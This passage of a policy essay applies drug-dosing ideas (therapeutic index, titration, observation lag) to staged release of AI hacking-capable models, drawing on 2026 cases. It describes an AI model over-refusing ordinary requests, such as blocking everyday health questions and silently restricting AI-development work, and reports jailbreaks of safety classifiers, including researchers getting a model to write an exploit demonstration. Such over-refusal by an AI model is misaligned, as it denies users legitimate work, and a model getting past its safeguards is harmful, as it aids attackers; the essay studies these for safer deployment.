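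Caps also limit the number of attacks. For the price of the rewrite, a criminal could buy about 700 attempts at networks like Zero Energy, but a $1,000 cap would allow only about six per account. That reduction matters if the harm comes from mass attacks on small businesses, but it helps little if even one successful attack on a hospital would be unacceptable.

### The strength of what a model will do

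A model might explain a security flaw, write code that exploits it, or carry out an entire attack. The useful dose is the weakest of these capabilities that lets defenders do their work, and the harmful dose is the weakest that gives attackers serious help. In cybersecurity the two can be close together. OpenAI acknowledged that restricting GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group would also prevent some legitimate defensive work (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*).

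Refusal rates are one way to measure strength. OpenAI tested its models with requests designed to trick them into giving forbidden cyber assistance. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%.

But the protection also depends on how often a user can try. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

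1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 59%.

Real attempts are not independent. A model that refuses one request will probably refuse a similar one, and repeated attempts may draw attention to the account. Even so, a refusal rate means little without a limit on attempts.

A refusal rate also doesn't measure how much help the model gives when it complies. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, measures this help more directly by asking models to find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the success rates.

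| Difficulty of the target | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra is clearly the stronger model, but the size of its lead depends on the difficulty of the target. It succeeds 4.5 times as often as the other model on easy targets, twice as often on medium ones and no more often on elite ones. It also did better on hard targets than on medium ones, so the difficulty levels are not evenly spaced. A developer can use such results to rank models but not to say that one is twice as strong as another, and a therapeutic index needs a scale on which "twice as much" has a meaning.

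The length of the tasks a model can complete comes closer to such a scale. AISI estimates how long a human would need for the hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If defenders needed help with two-hour tasks and serious attacks took 20 hours, the therapeutic index would be 20 divided by 2, or 10.

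The measure of strength then depends on the amount of use, because the same model has a two-hour horizon under one cap and a 14-hour horizon under another. The longer estimates are also rough. AISI notes that they rely on only six tasks of eight hours or more, with few human timings for comparison.

Errors in measuring strength are more likely to make a model look too safe than too dangerous. Outside testers often get only days with a model. Two groups, one of them AISI, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). More time and deeper access can correct mistakes in both directions. But a tester who runs out of time or tokens will record a failure where a patient attacker might succeed, which makes the harmful dose look larger than it is.

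### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

A patient whose thyroid still makes some hormone needs less levothyroxine than one whose thyroid makes none, because the tablet adds to the hormone already in the blood. Existing AI models and other tools are a similar background exposure, and the marginal risk of each release is the risk it adds to that background.

Developers therefore have to decide what to compare a new model with. Suppose a criminal group has a 10% chance of breaking into a certain company without AI, a 30% chance with the best model anyone can download, and a 35% chance with a new model. The new model's marginal risk is 25 percentage points if the baseline is no AI, and five if it is the tools already available.

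The argument for the lower figure is that it measures the effect of the decision to release. If the company withholds its model, the group will use the free one, and its chance of success will still be 30%. A developer that counts all 25 points would be blaming its release for harm that withholding the model wouldn't prevent.

The argument against using only marginal risk is that small increases add up. If five companies in turn release models that each add five percentage points to the chance of a break-in, that chance rises from 30% to 55%, though each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of only five points. Each release also raises the baseline for the next, and the next company can cite it as a reason to go ahead. A fixed baseline would show the total increase, even if it exaggerates the effect of any one decision. A developer can report both figures, using the marginal increase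 to judge its own release and the total to judge whether the whole industry is moving too fast.

A company should measure a model's benefits against the same baseline as its harms, whichever baseline it chooses. If criminals can already download an equally good hacking tool, so can defenders, and the new model adds little for either side. Comparing the marginal harm with the total benefit would make almost any release look worthwhile.

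The background level in cybersecurity is rising quickly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that by August 2026 models could break into weakly defended company networks without human help, and that this ability was no longer confined to a few closed models. The Decoder reports that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on one of AISI's tests. If that gap persists, a capability that adds a great deal of risk today may add little in a year. But AISI cautions that its comparison does not predict whether open-weight models will match more recent jumps, such as Claude Mythos Preview's.

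Marginal risk also differs between kinds of attack. The survey *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) assesses it separately for different existing attacks on people. Evidence from AISI's networks suggests that a new model that can break into only weakly defended companies adds less risk than one that can break into well-defended ones.

Biologists can measure marginal risk more directly with controlled trials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of whether AI models help people with little laboratory experience complete five tasks. Together, the tasks represent the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to do the work by hand because written tests don't measure practical laboratory skill.

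*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers work on a computer instead. Ten people without a scientific or technical background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with such a background did longer programming tasks. Most of the 47 completed only one task, so differences in their ability could easily obscure the AI's effect.

The baseline in this kind of trial is the group without AI, so a developer who wants to know what a new model adds to existing ones would need another group that uses an older model. These trials also test only one dose of AI, while drug developers usually test several doses because two points are not enough to draw a curve. A trial of mid-2025 models provides little evidence about the dose at which much stronger models from late 2026 would become dangerous.

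Anthropic ran two biological trials on Claude Mythos Preview as part of a wider assessment. It concluded that, with its precautions in place, the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". It expected the risk from new kinds of weapons to stay low even after a general release, though with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic withheld the model largely because of its hacking skills.

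### Why a model has no single index

The same model can have a fairly wide window for one use and a narrow one for another, as Claude Mythos Preview does. Drugs vary in a similar way. A dose of Palladone that relieved pain in a patient used to opioids could stop another person's breathing. A drug's therapeutic index applies to a particular treatment and group of patients, and an index for AI would have to be at least as specific.

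The harmful dose depends partly on the user's skill. An experienced attacker might need the model for only one difficult step, whereas a beginner needs it to carry out the whole attack. AISI tested what GPT-6.2 Astra could do alone, not how much it would help a human attacker, so the harmful dose for an experienced attacker could be well below $168.

The harmful dose also depends on the target's defences. OpenAI builds this into its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets. If most companies improved their security, an unchanged model that meets the threshold today might no longer do so.

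Active defenders could change the shape of the curve as well as its position. In AISI's tests, a model that made a mistake could try again, so more tokens led to more success. On a defended network, every extra hour also gives the security team another chance to notice the intruder. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre observed that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Against an alert team, a long attack by such a model might be less likely to succeed than a short one.

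A developer would therefore have to recalculate the index often. The median cost of breaking into Zero Energy fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. A spending cap based on the older model's median would be more than two and a half times as high as one based on the newer model's.

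## How developers limit access, and what each limit controls

Developers limit access in ways that control different kinds of dose, so they can restrict one kind and leave the others unrestricted.

| Limit | What the developer looks at | Dose it controls | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | An applicant's identity, purpose and security | Number and kind of users | How much each user does |
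| Safeguards | Each request and each answer | Strength of what the model will do | Number of users and amount of use |
| Rate limits | Tokens or money an account has used | Amount of use per account | Number of accounts and strength |
| Expansion by steps | Evidence from the step before, or a timetable | Any of the three, over time | Whatever the step does not change |

Anthropic used all four in 2026 on the family of models that began with Claude Mythos Preview.

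### Checking who the users are

Project Glasswing, which started in April 2026, relied almost entirely on vetting. Its roughly 50 initial members included Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to *Section 3*, a summary of the model's system card, Anthropic's classifiers (automated filters that detect possible misuse) did not block these users' requests because the release was limited to trusted defenders.

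Anthropic did little to limit the amount of use either. *Claude Project Glasswing* lists a price of $125 per million output tokens and up to $100 million in usage credits. If 50 organisations had shared the full credits equally, each could have bought 16 billion output tokens. That is 160 times the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for one attempt on The Last Ones, its simulated company network. The arrangement's safety therefore depended on choosing the right organisations.

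In October Anthropic introduced a more systematic way to get access. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. The middle tier covers penetration testing, in which a company authorises an attack on its own systems to find weak points.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
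| Defense | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Attack tests on power grids or interbank payment systems | Organisations | 25 | None |

Higher tiers require more evidence from applicants. An independent researcher who wants Defense Access must show a government ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent test report, contract or client reference. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for the top tier.

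Anthropic can check a business registration independently, but applicants only have to attest that they run background checks and protect their accounts properly. Anthropic can also turn down an applicant for reasons unrelated to honesty. It considers whether a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

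Each tier unlocks different work, so this vetting controls the strength of the capabilities available as well as the number of users. Some uses, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, are forbidden in all three tiers. The limits of 75 and 25 users are less restrictive than they look, because they cap the number of people, not the amount of work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are copies of a model working on parts of a task. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, so 25 users could direct a great deal of work. The limits also apply to each organisation separately, so the total number of users grows with every approval.

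Vetting gives AI companies a good deal of power over the cybersecurity industry, because they now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

### One model in two strengths

American pharmacies sell 200 mg ibuprofen tablets to anyone but require a prescription for 800 mg tablets. Similarly, on June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same AI model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

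Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that the older model lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no switch, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

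This release raised one dose, the number of users, from about 200 organisations to anyone with an account. It lowered another, the cybersecurity capability available to most users, to that of an older model. The safeguards therefore had to prevent misuse by a far larger and less trustworthy group.

Anthropic published several kinds of evidence that Fable 5's safeguards would resist jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round them. An outside partner tested the model with harmful single requests about cyberattacks, and it complied with none, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Outsiders also spent more than 1,000 hours looking for faults in a bug bounty, a programme that pays them for what they find. They found no universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

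Anthropic thinks that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, so it aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect an attacker before they do much damage. It therefore began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, which helps it notice attacks spread over many requests. Safeguards of this kind control strength only while someone also monitors how people use the model.

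### False refusals

A classifier cannot separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so a developer has to choose between blocking more harmless requests and allowing more harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway. A minor jailbreak may then unblock only requests in this band. Doctors leave a similar margin when they aim for a drug level well below the toxic one.

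Serious attackers are rare among a model's users, so even a very good classifier will mostly interrupt people with ordinary requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every million sessions involve a serious attempt at an attack, and that a classifier catches all of them by flagging 40,000 sessions. Then 399 of every 400 flagged sessions belong to people who had no attack in mind. Even if the developer removes 85% of the false alarms, the classifier will still flag about 60 innocent sessions for every attack.

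The margin was widest in biology, where Fable 5 launched with almost all questions blocked, including those about everyday health. Anthropic defends this choice in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), arguing that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. On August 7 it introduced a retrained classifier that, in the company's tests, sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. People could then ask about symptoms or laboratory results, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Professional biologists therefore gained little, and Anthropic set up a separate access programme for them with the US government.

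In cybersecurity the margin first grew and then shrank. In late June Anthropic added a classifier that blocked one reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. With the next version, Fable 5.1, it began letting everyone search for software flaws, but not write exploits for them. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic expects this and other changes to reduce cybersecurity interruptions by about 60% per session in its coding product. The safeguards also vary with a model's abilities. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions with Claude Opus 5 than with Fable 5.

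Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, the difference between their test scores roughly measures how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The safeguards therefore eliminated about one in twelve successes, even with a weaker model taking over the blocked tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a much smaller gap on a test of scientific computing, where Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. These averages don't show how much the effect varies between users, since safeguards that a programmer may never notice may make the model useless to a virologist.

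Users can complain about false refusals only if they know about them. At launch, Fable 5 also limited requests about developing advanced AI models, without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. After users objected, the company made the restriction visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" (Fortune, 2026). A hidden safeguard is harder for attackers to study, but the developer loses complaints from legitimate users, which are one of the main ways to find out that the margin is too wide.

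### Caps that people can pay to exceed

Rate limits could work like a maximum daily dose, but Anthropic used them on these models mainly to manage demand. When Fable 5 launched, subscribers could use it at no extra cost until June 22, after which they would have to buy usage credits. The company said this was because demand would be high and hard to predict. In July, it let subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on the model for one week. By October, vetted users on its Max plan had a similar allowance, shared between Mythos 5.1 and Fable.

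A user who reaches any of these caps can pay to continue, so the caps reduce casual use but barely affect a criminal who expects a large return. Falling prices weaken them further. For $1,000, a customer could buy 8 million tokens of output from Mythos Preview in April, 20 million from Fable 5 in June and 25 million from Fable 5.2 in November. The same budget therefore bought more than three times as much output by November, without any decision to widen access.

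Users can also get around a per-account cap by opening more accounts, and Anthropic reports that companies that distil its models often use thousands of fake accounts. The cap limits total use only if the developer can tell which accounts belong together, which requires some form of vetting.

Caps are more useful for slowing people down. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get past the safeguards on a short task. If a developer allowed only 100 turns a day, the same search would take four days, giving the developer more time to catch it. A cap used this way can be above the harmful dose, as long as it makes an attack last longer than the developer takes to notice it.

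### Giving users the results but not the model

In August Anthropic found a way to widen access without vetting users individually or letting them instruct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do that.

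Anthropic therefore put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs. Customers on the Enterprise plan could use Claude Security without gaining access to Mythos anywhere else. Other security companies could build the model into their own products on similar terms. By autumn, vetted firms could also apply to run Mythos for their clients, provided their own staff operated the model and reviewed whatever the client received. Anthropic had not yet opened applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

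This limit controls the strength of Mythos's help by restricting the form of its answers. Some risk remains, because a description of a flaw also helps an attacker who wants to exploit it. Customers may scan only code they own, but a dishonest one might submit a copy of widely used open-source software and learn its weaknesses. That customer would still have to write the exploit without Mythos.

A rate limit only sets a point on the existing dose-response curves, but a product that delivers patches and not exploits can widen the therapeutic window. It keeps much of the benefit and removes much of the harm, so the number of users at which the capability becomes harmful should rise further above the number at which it becomes useful. Careful vetting has the same effect. A capability that fails the proposed test when a developer offers it to everyone as a chatbot might therefore pass in another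 form.

### From 50 organisations to everyone

Project Glasswing at first widened access in steps. On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new members came from more than 15 countries and filled gaps in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before joining. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

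That fourfold increase was small given that Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The first two doublings took about eight weeks. At that pace, going from 200 to 200,000 would take about ten more doublings, or about 40 weeks. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. With gradual vetting, most defenders might have gained access only as attackers were getting similar tools elsewhere.

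These figures make the useful dose harder to define, because it depends on which benefit is counted. If the aim is to repair software that the world shares, a few hundred organisations can do much of the work. The useful dose could then be the 200 organisations whose code everyone else depends on, and the window could still be wide. But every hospital and utility also has systems of its own to check, and if the aim includes those, the useful dose is 200,000 organisations. The harmful dose would then have to be in the millions to leave a wide window, and criminals would almost certainly get hold of some accounts long before that.

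Anthropic avoided the problem by changing what it made more widely available. In April, it had said it hoped to offer Mythos-level capabilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. On June 2, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built such safeguards yet. On June 9, it said its safeguards were robust enough and released Fable 5.

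Anthropic's change of position within a week was probably less sudden than it looks. The company had worked on the safeguards for months, and in the month before the launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers assigned to them. But neither announcement gave a measurable threshold, such as the number of hours the safeguards must withstand expert attackers, so outsiders could see that Anthropic had set a condition but could not check whether it had met it.

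### The order that took both models offline

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The order barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

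A developer can restrict access only by what it knows about its users. Anthropic could distinguish Glasswing partners from the public, but it had never needed to separate Americans from foreigners. Its business customers had the same problem with their own users, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that they might also have to control indirect use, such as a foreign employee using an internal tool that sends requests to the model.

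The Amazon technique had increased one dose, the strength of what Fable 5 would do, but the government's order reduced another, the number of people who could use it. Cutting the number of users was a quick way to contain a problem whose size nobody yet knew. The lasting remedy was the new classifier, which reduced the strength again.

Access then returned in steps. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again (about 100, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was under similar pressure and had been asked to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

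Anthropic's tests suggest that the jailbreak added very little risk. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model the company tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models it had tested, and it reports that researchers at the US government's AI testing centre agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

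The episode lasted nearly three weeks partly because the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four criteria:

- how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily people can find it

The first of these is the same as marginal risk, and the Amazon technique would score close to zero on it. A shared scale would help developers and governments decide in advance which findings justify moving back a stage, much as a doctor decides which side effects would be bad enough to lower a dose.

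### Stages and permanent tiers

Staged release implies that access will widen if things go well. Many restrictions on AI models instead divide users into fixed groups with different access. Similarly, a pharmacist may sell weaker ibuprofen tablets freely with no plan to do the same for stronger ones later. Anthropic's 2026 releases include both arrangements.

| Release | Who could use it | Stage or tier | Condition for wider access |
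|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | About 50 vetted organisations, later about 200 | Stage | Safeguards strong enough for general release |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Everyone, with risky requests sent to a weaker model | Stage | More precise safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Glasswing partners | Tier | Vetting of each new organisation |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November) | Everyone for Fable, approved applicants for Mythos | Tiers | Approval of each applicant |

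The division was settled by the November release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two as one model, with Fable available to all users and Mythos to organisations that apply through the cybersecurity or life sciences programme. More people can join the upper tier over time, and many have. In April, only organisations selected by Anthropic could use Mythos, but by November an independent researcher with a paid subscription could apply for its defensive functions. That researcher still has to prove who they are, and nothing Anthropic learns from existing users will open Mythos to people who haven't applied.

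OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which became generally available in September, is harder to classify as a stage or a tier. OpenAI described the limits on the model's advanced cybersecurity features as initial, which suggests a stage. The limits will have become a tier if the company later opens those features only to defenders who pass its checks, as it did with the less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

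Even the real stages differ from titration. A doctor raises a dose after seeing how the patient responded to the last one, whereas Anthropic's stated conditions concerned the quality of its safeguards. It let Fable 5.1 search for flaws after improving its classifiers and finding no critical jailbreak. Relying on safeguards makes sense where a single failure could be disastrous, since nobody should wait for the harm to appear. But it also means a step can go well without the developer learning much about how close the harmful level is.

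Tiered access doesn't need a wide window the way staged release does, because it has no later steps that might overshoot. A developer who gives a fixed group the full-strength model and everyone else a weaker version only needs to be confident that both groups are at a safe level now. The proposed test therefore applies most directly to plans to widen access further, and much of what companies call staged access involves no such plan.

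### Laws and company frameworks

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary 2025 document that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, contains the closest official counterpart to titration. It lists staged access as an example of a safety measure. A developer might limit a model to vetted users, widen access gradually based on monitoring after release, or withhold the model's weights at first. The code offers these as options and does not specify how much monitoring should come before each step.

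Anthropic worked with the US government on the approach behind a June 2, 2026 executive order on advanced AI. By the company's account, the order sets up a clearinghouse through which agencies share information about software vulnerabilities. Anthropic has promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that someone other than the developer can look for problems before public release. The company wants binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers. Ten days after the executive order, another order took Anthropic's models offline under export controls, which restrict access by nationality rather than by how people would use a model.

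Company frameworks are mostly based on how capable a model is. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines tiers of risk, each with its own precautions. Mythos 5.1 was more capable in biology than Mythos 5 but fell short of the next tier, so Anthropic released it with the same restrictions. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity describes what a model can do to well-protected targets, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also ties precautions to levels of capability.

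A capability threshold works like a rule that pharmacists must lock up any drug above a certain potency. It determines when a developer starts restricting a model, but not how many people can safely have it afterwards. Under such a rule, expanding access from 200 organisations to 2,000 would not by itself require new precautions, because the model would be no more capable. To apply the proposed test, a developer would have to add limits on exposure and justify each increase with evidence.

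## What each step of a staged release can teach

Doctors raise some doses in steps because a drug's effect can lag behind the dose. Digoxin, a heart drug, moves slowly from the blood to the place where it acts, so a dose takes about six hours to show its full effect. If a patient needs it to work quickly, doctors start with a large amount called a loading dose, which they commonly split into three parts given eight hours apart. This lets them see the full effect of each part before giving the next, and withhold the next if the patient shows signs of poisoning.

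The method works because the eight-hour wait is longer than the six hours harm takes to appear. In a staged release, the corresponding delay is the observation lag, the time between an exposure and when its harm becomes visible. A step can show whether the next one is safe only if the developer waits at least that long and then acts on what it has found.

### Two drug trials that moved too fast

In March 2006 six healthy volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody that activates the immune system's T cells. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that monkeys had tolerated for four weeks (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*). All six suffered a violent immune reaction and multiple organ failure, and needed intensive care.

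A doctor who treated the volunteers told the press that staff had given them the drug at ten-minute intervals (HealthDay's *Botched Drug Test Stirs Ethical Concerns*). The whole group therefore received it within about an hour, and the first volunteer was already ill when the sixth was given the drug. A gap of a few hours would probably have limited the injuries to one person. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007) reports that an official inquiry concluded that staff should have treated the volunteers one by one, with time to observe each.

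People turned out to be far more sensitive to the drug than monkeys, so the 500-fold margin was less cautious than it had looked. An AI developer could be just as wrong about the harmful level of exposure, and short gaps between steps would leave no time to discover the error.

Ten years later, a trial in Rennes, France, left much longer gaps and still ended in a death. The drug, BIA 10-2474, blocks an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. According to the French medicines regulator's expert inquiry, *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (ANSM, 2016), 84 volunteers had already taken the drug without serious harm. Some had taken a single dose of up to 100 mg, and others up to 20 mg a day for ten days.

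In January 2016 six more volunteers began taking 50 mg a day. On the fifth evening one went into hospital and later died. Staff gave the other five their sixth dose the next morning, before getting the results of the hospitalized volunteer's brain scan. Four of the five then developed neurological symptoms, and two still had trouble with coordination and memory when they left hospital.

The committee thought the drug had probably built up in the brain until it passed a threshold. Volunteers on lower doses had shown no warning signs. Those on 20 mg a day had taken 200 mg in total, while those who fell ill had taken 250 to 300 mg.

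The team also needed blood-level results only from two steps earlier before raising the dose, so when the 50 mg group started, the newest results came from people on 10 mg. The increase from 20 to 50 mg was proportionally the largest between the repeated doses, and it came when the risk was highest. The volunteers' results showed that 5 mg blocked the enzyme almost completely, so higher doses could add a good deal of risk but little benefit.

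The committee recommended waiting for results from the step immediately below, staggering the doses within each group, and making the proportional increases smaller towards the top of the range. *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* describes the rules that followed both accidents. EMA wrote its first guideline on such trials after TGN1412, and the Rennes trial prompted a revision that took effect in February 2018.

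An AI developer would repeat the Rennes mistake if it expanded a release from 200 organisations to 500 based only on what it had learned from the first 100.

### How far access can run ahead of the evidence

Suppose a developer doubles access every two months, and a harm takes six months to become visible. By the time the first reports arrive, access has doubled three times, so eight times as many organisations have the model as when the harm began. In general, if the lag is L months and the developer doubles access every s months,

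exposure at discovery / exposure that caused the harm = 2^(L/s)

| Observation lag | Doubling every month | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 times | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 64 times | 8 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | 4,096 times | 64 times | 4 times |

The formula treats growth as smooth. If access widens in steps instead, a developer that always waits slightly longer than the lag will see each step's harm before taking the next.

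The lag uses up part of the therapeutic window. In the earlier example, harm from the hacking model becomes unacceptable at 5,000 organisations. If access grows eightfold before anyone notices a problem, detectable harm has to begin by the time 625 organisations have the model. Otherwise the company will pass 5,000 before it has a reason to stop.

Let M be the ratio between the exposure at which harm becomes unacceptable and the exposure at which the first detectable harm begins. The developer can stop in time if 2^(L/s) is no more than M, which means that

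s ≥ L / log₂ M

With a six-month lag, a margin of 8 allows a doubling every two months, while a margin of 2 allows a doubling only every six months. This reverses the rule for drugs, where a narrow window calls for shorter intervals between doses because the body keeps removing the drug. Access doesn't wear off in the same way, so a narrow margin calls for longer intervals.

Even a careful pilot can miss harms that take a long time to appear. Attarwala also describes fialuridine, an experimental drug for hepatitis B. An initial check of 43 patients who took it for two or four weeks found no sign of liver damage. In the thirteenth week of a later trial, one patient's liver suddenly began to fail. The researchers took every patient off the drug, but the harm continued because the drug had already accumulated in the patients' DNA. Five patients died, and two survived only with liver transplants.

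Waiting at every step for slow harms to appear may be impractical for AI. If each step doubled the number of organisations with access and lasted six months, going from 200 to 200,000 would take about five years, and Anthropic expected competitors to catch up within a year. The company opened Claude Fable 5 to the public about nine weeks after Project Glasswing began, so any harm that took longer than that to appear could not have influenced the decision.

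A developer can also shorten the lag, for example by monitoring how people use the model instead of waiting for victims to report attacks. This works better for some harms than others. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

### What a clean record can rule out

Even after the lag has passed, an absence of incidents proves less than it seems to. Suppose each organisation with access has the same independent probability p of causing a serious incident. The chance that n organisations cause none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest value of p that is still plausible, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5%:

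(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If 150 organisations have caused no incident, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/150, or 2%. With 50 organisations, the limit is about 6%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 organisations without an incident.

The approximation is less accurate for very small groups, but the exact formula shows how weak the Rennes evidence is. Six volunteers took 20 mg a day without serious harm, which is compatible with a true rate of serious harm as high as 39% at that dose. Their results also don't measure the rate at 50 mg.

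The 3/n limit is a reason to widen access by a fixed proportion at each step. If n organisations have had no incidents and the developer admits another n, the highest plausible rate would produce n × 3/n = 3 incidents among the newcomers. That number is the same whether access goes from 50 to 100 or from 5,000 to 10,000, but a jump from 200 to 200,000 could produce about 3,000 incidents. Doubling therefore keeps the plausible number of incidents from each step roughly constant, provided the newcomers resemble the existing users. Whether three incidents are acceptable depends on how bad each one could be.

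A lag weakens this protection, because harm at organisations that joined recently hasn't had time to appear. If the lag is six months and the number of organisations doubles every two months, only one organisation in eight has had access long enough for harm to appear. The next doubling could then produce 24 incidents instead of three.

Undetected incidents further weaken the evidence from a clean record. If the developer notices only half of them, a clean record from 150 organisations is compatible with an incident rate of 4%. The organisations may also not be independent. If many use the same login provider, one break-in there could expose them all, and the 150 organisations would provide much less evidence than 150 independent ones.

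### Why vetted users reveal little about everyone else

The 3/n limit applies only to people like those in the group. A clean record among 150 vetted organisations is equally likely whether one in 100 members of the public is a criminal or one in a million, because the group contains no members of the public. Admitting thousands more vetted organisations would not change this. Similarly, a study of Palladone in patients used to opioids could not show how dangerous the capsule was for someone who had never taken an opioid.

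Vetted users can still teach a developer a great deal about what a model can do. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that Glasswing members had found more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems by June. That result is good evidence of the benefit to defenders, and it also indicates how much an attacker could find with the same model, even though no attacker was using it.

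Vetted users can also reveal accidents. If a model sometimes deletes the wrong files, it will do so for honest users as well as dishonest ones. Accidents may be more common among the public, since professionals are more likely to check the model's work, but the developer will at least discover that the problem exists.

Early users can also show where safeguards block legitimate work, but Glasswing members could not, because Anthropic's classifiers did not block their requests. A developer could get some of the same information by running a classifier without letting it block anything and counting the requests it would have blocked. According to TechSpot, Anthropic's head of product management said testing and feedback since April had shaped the release of Fable 5.

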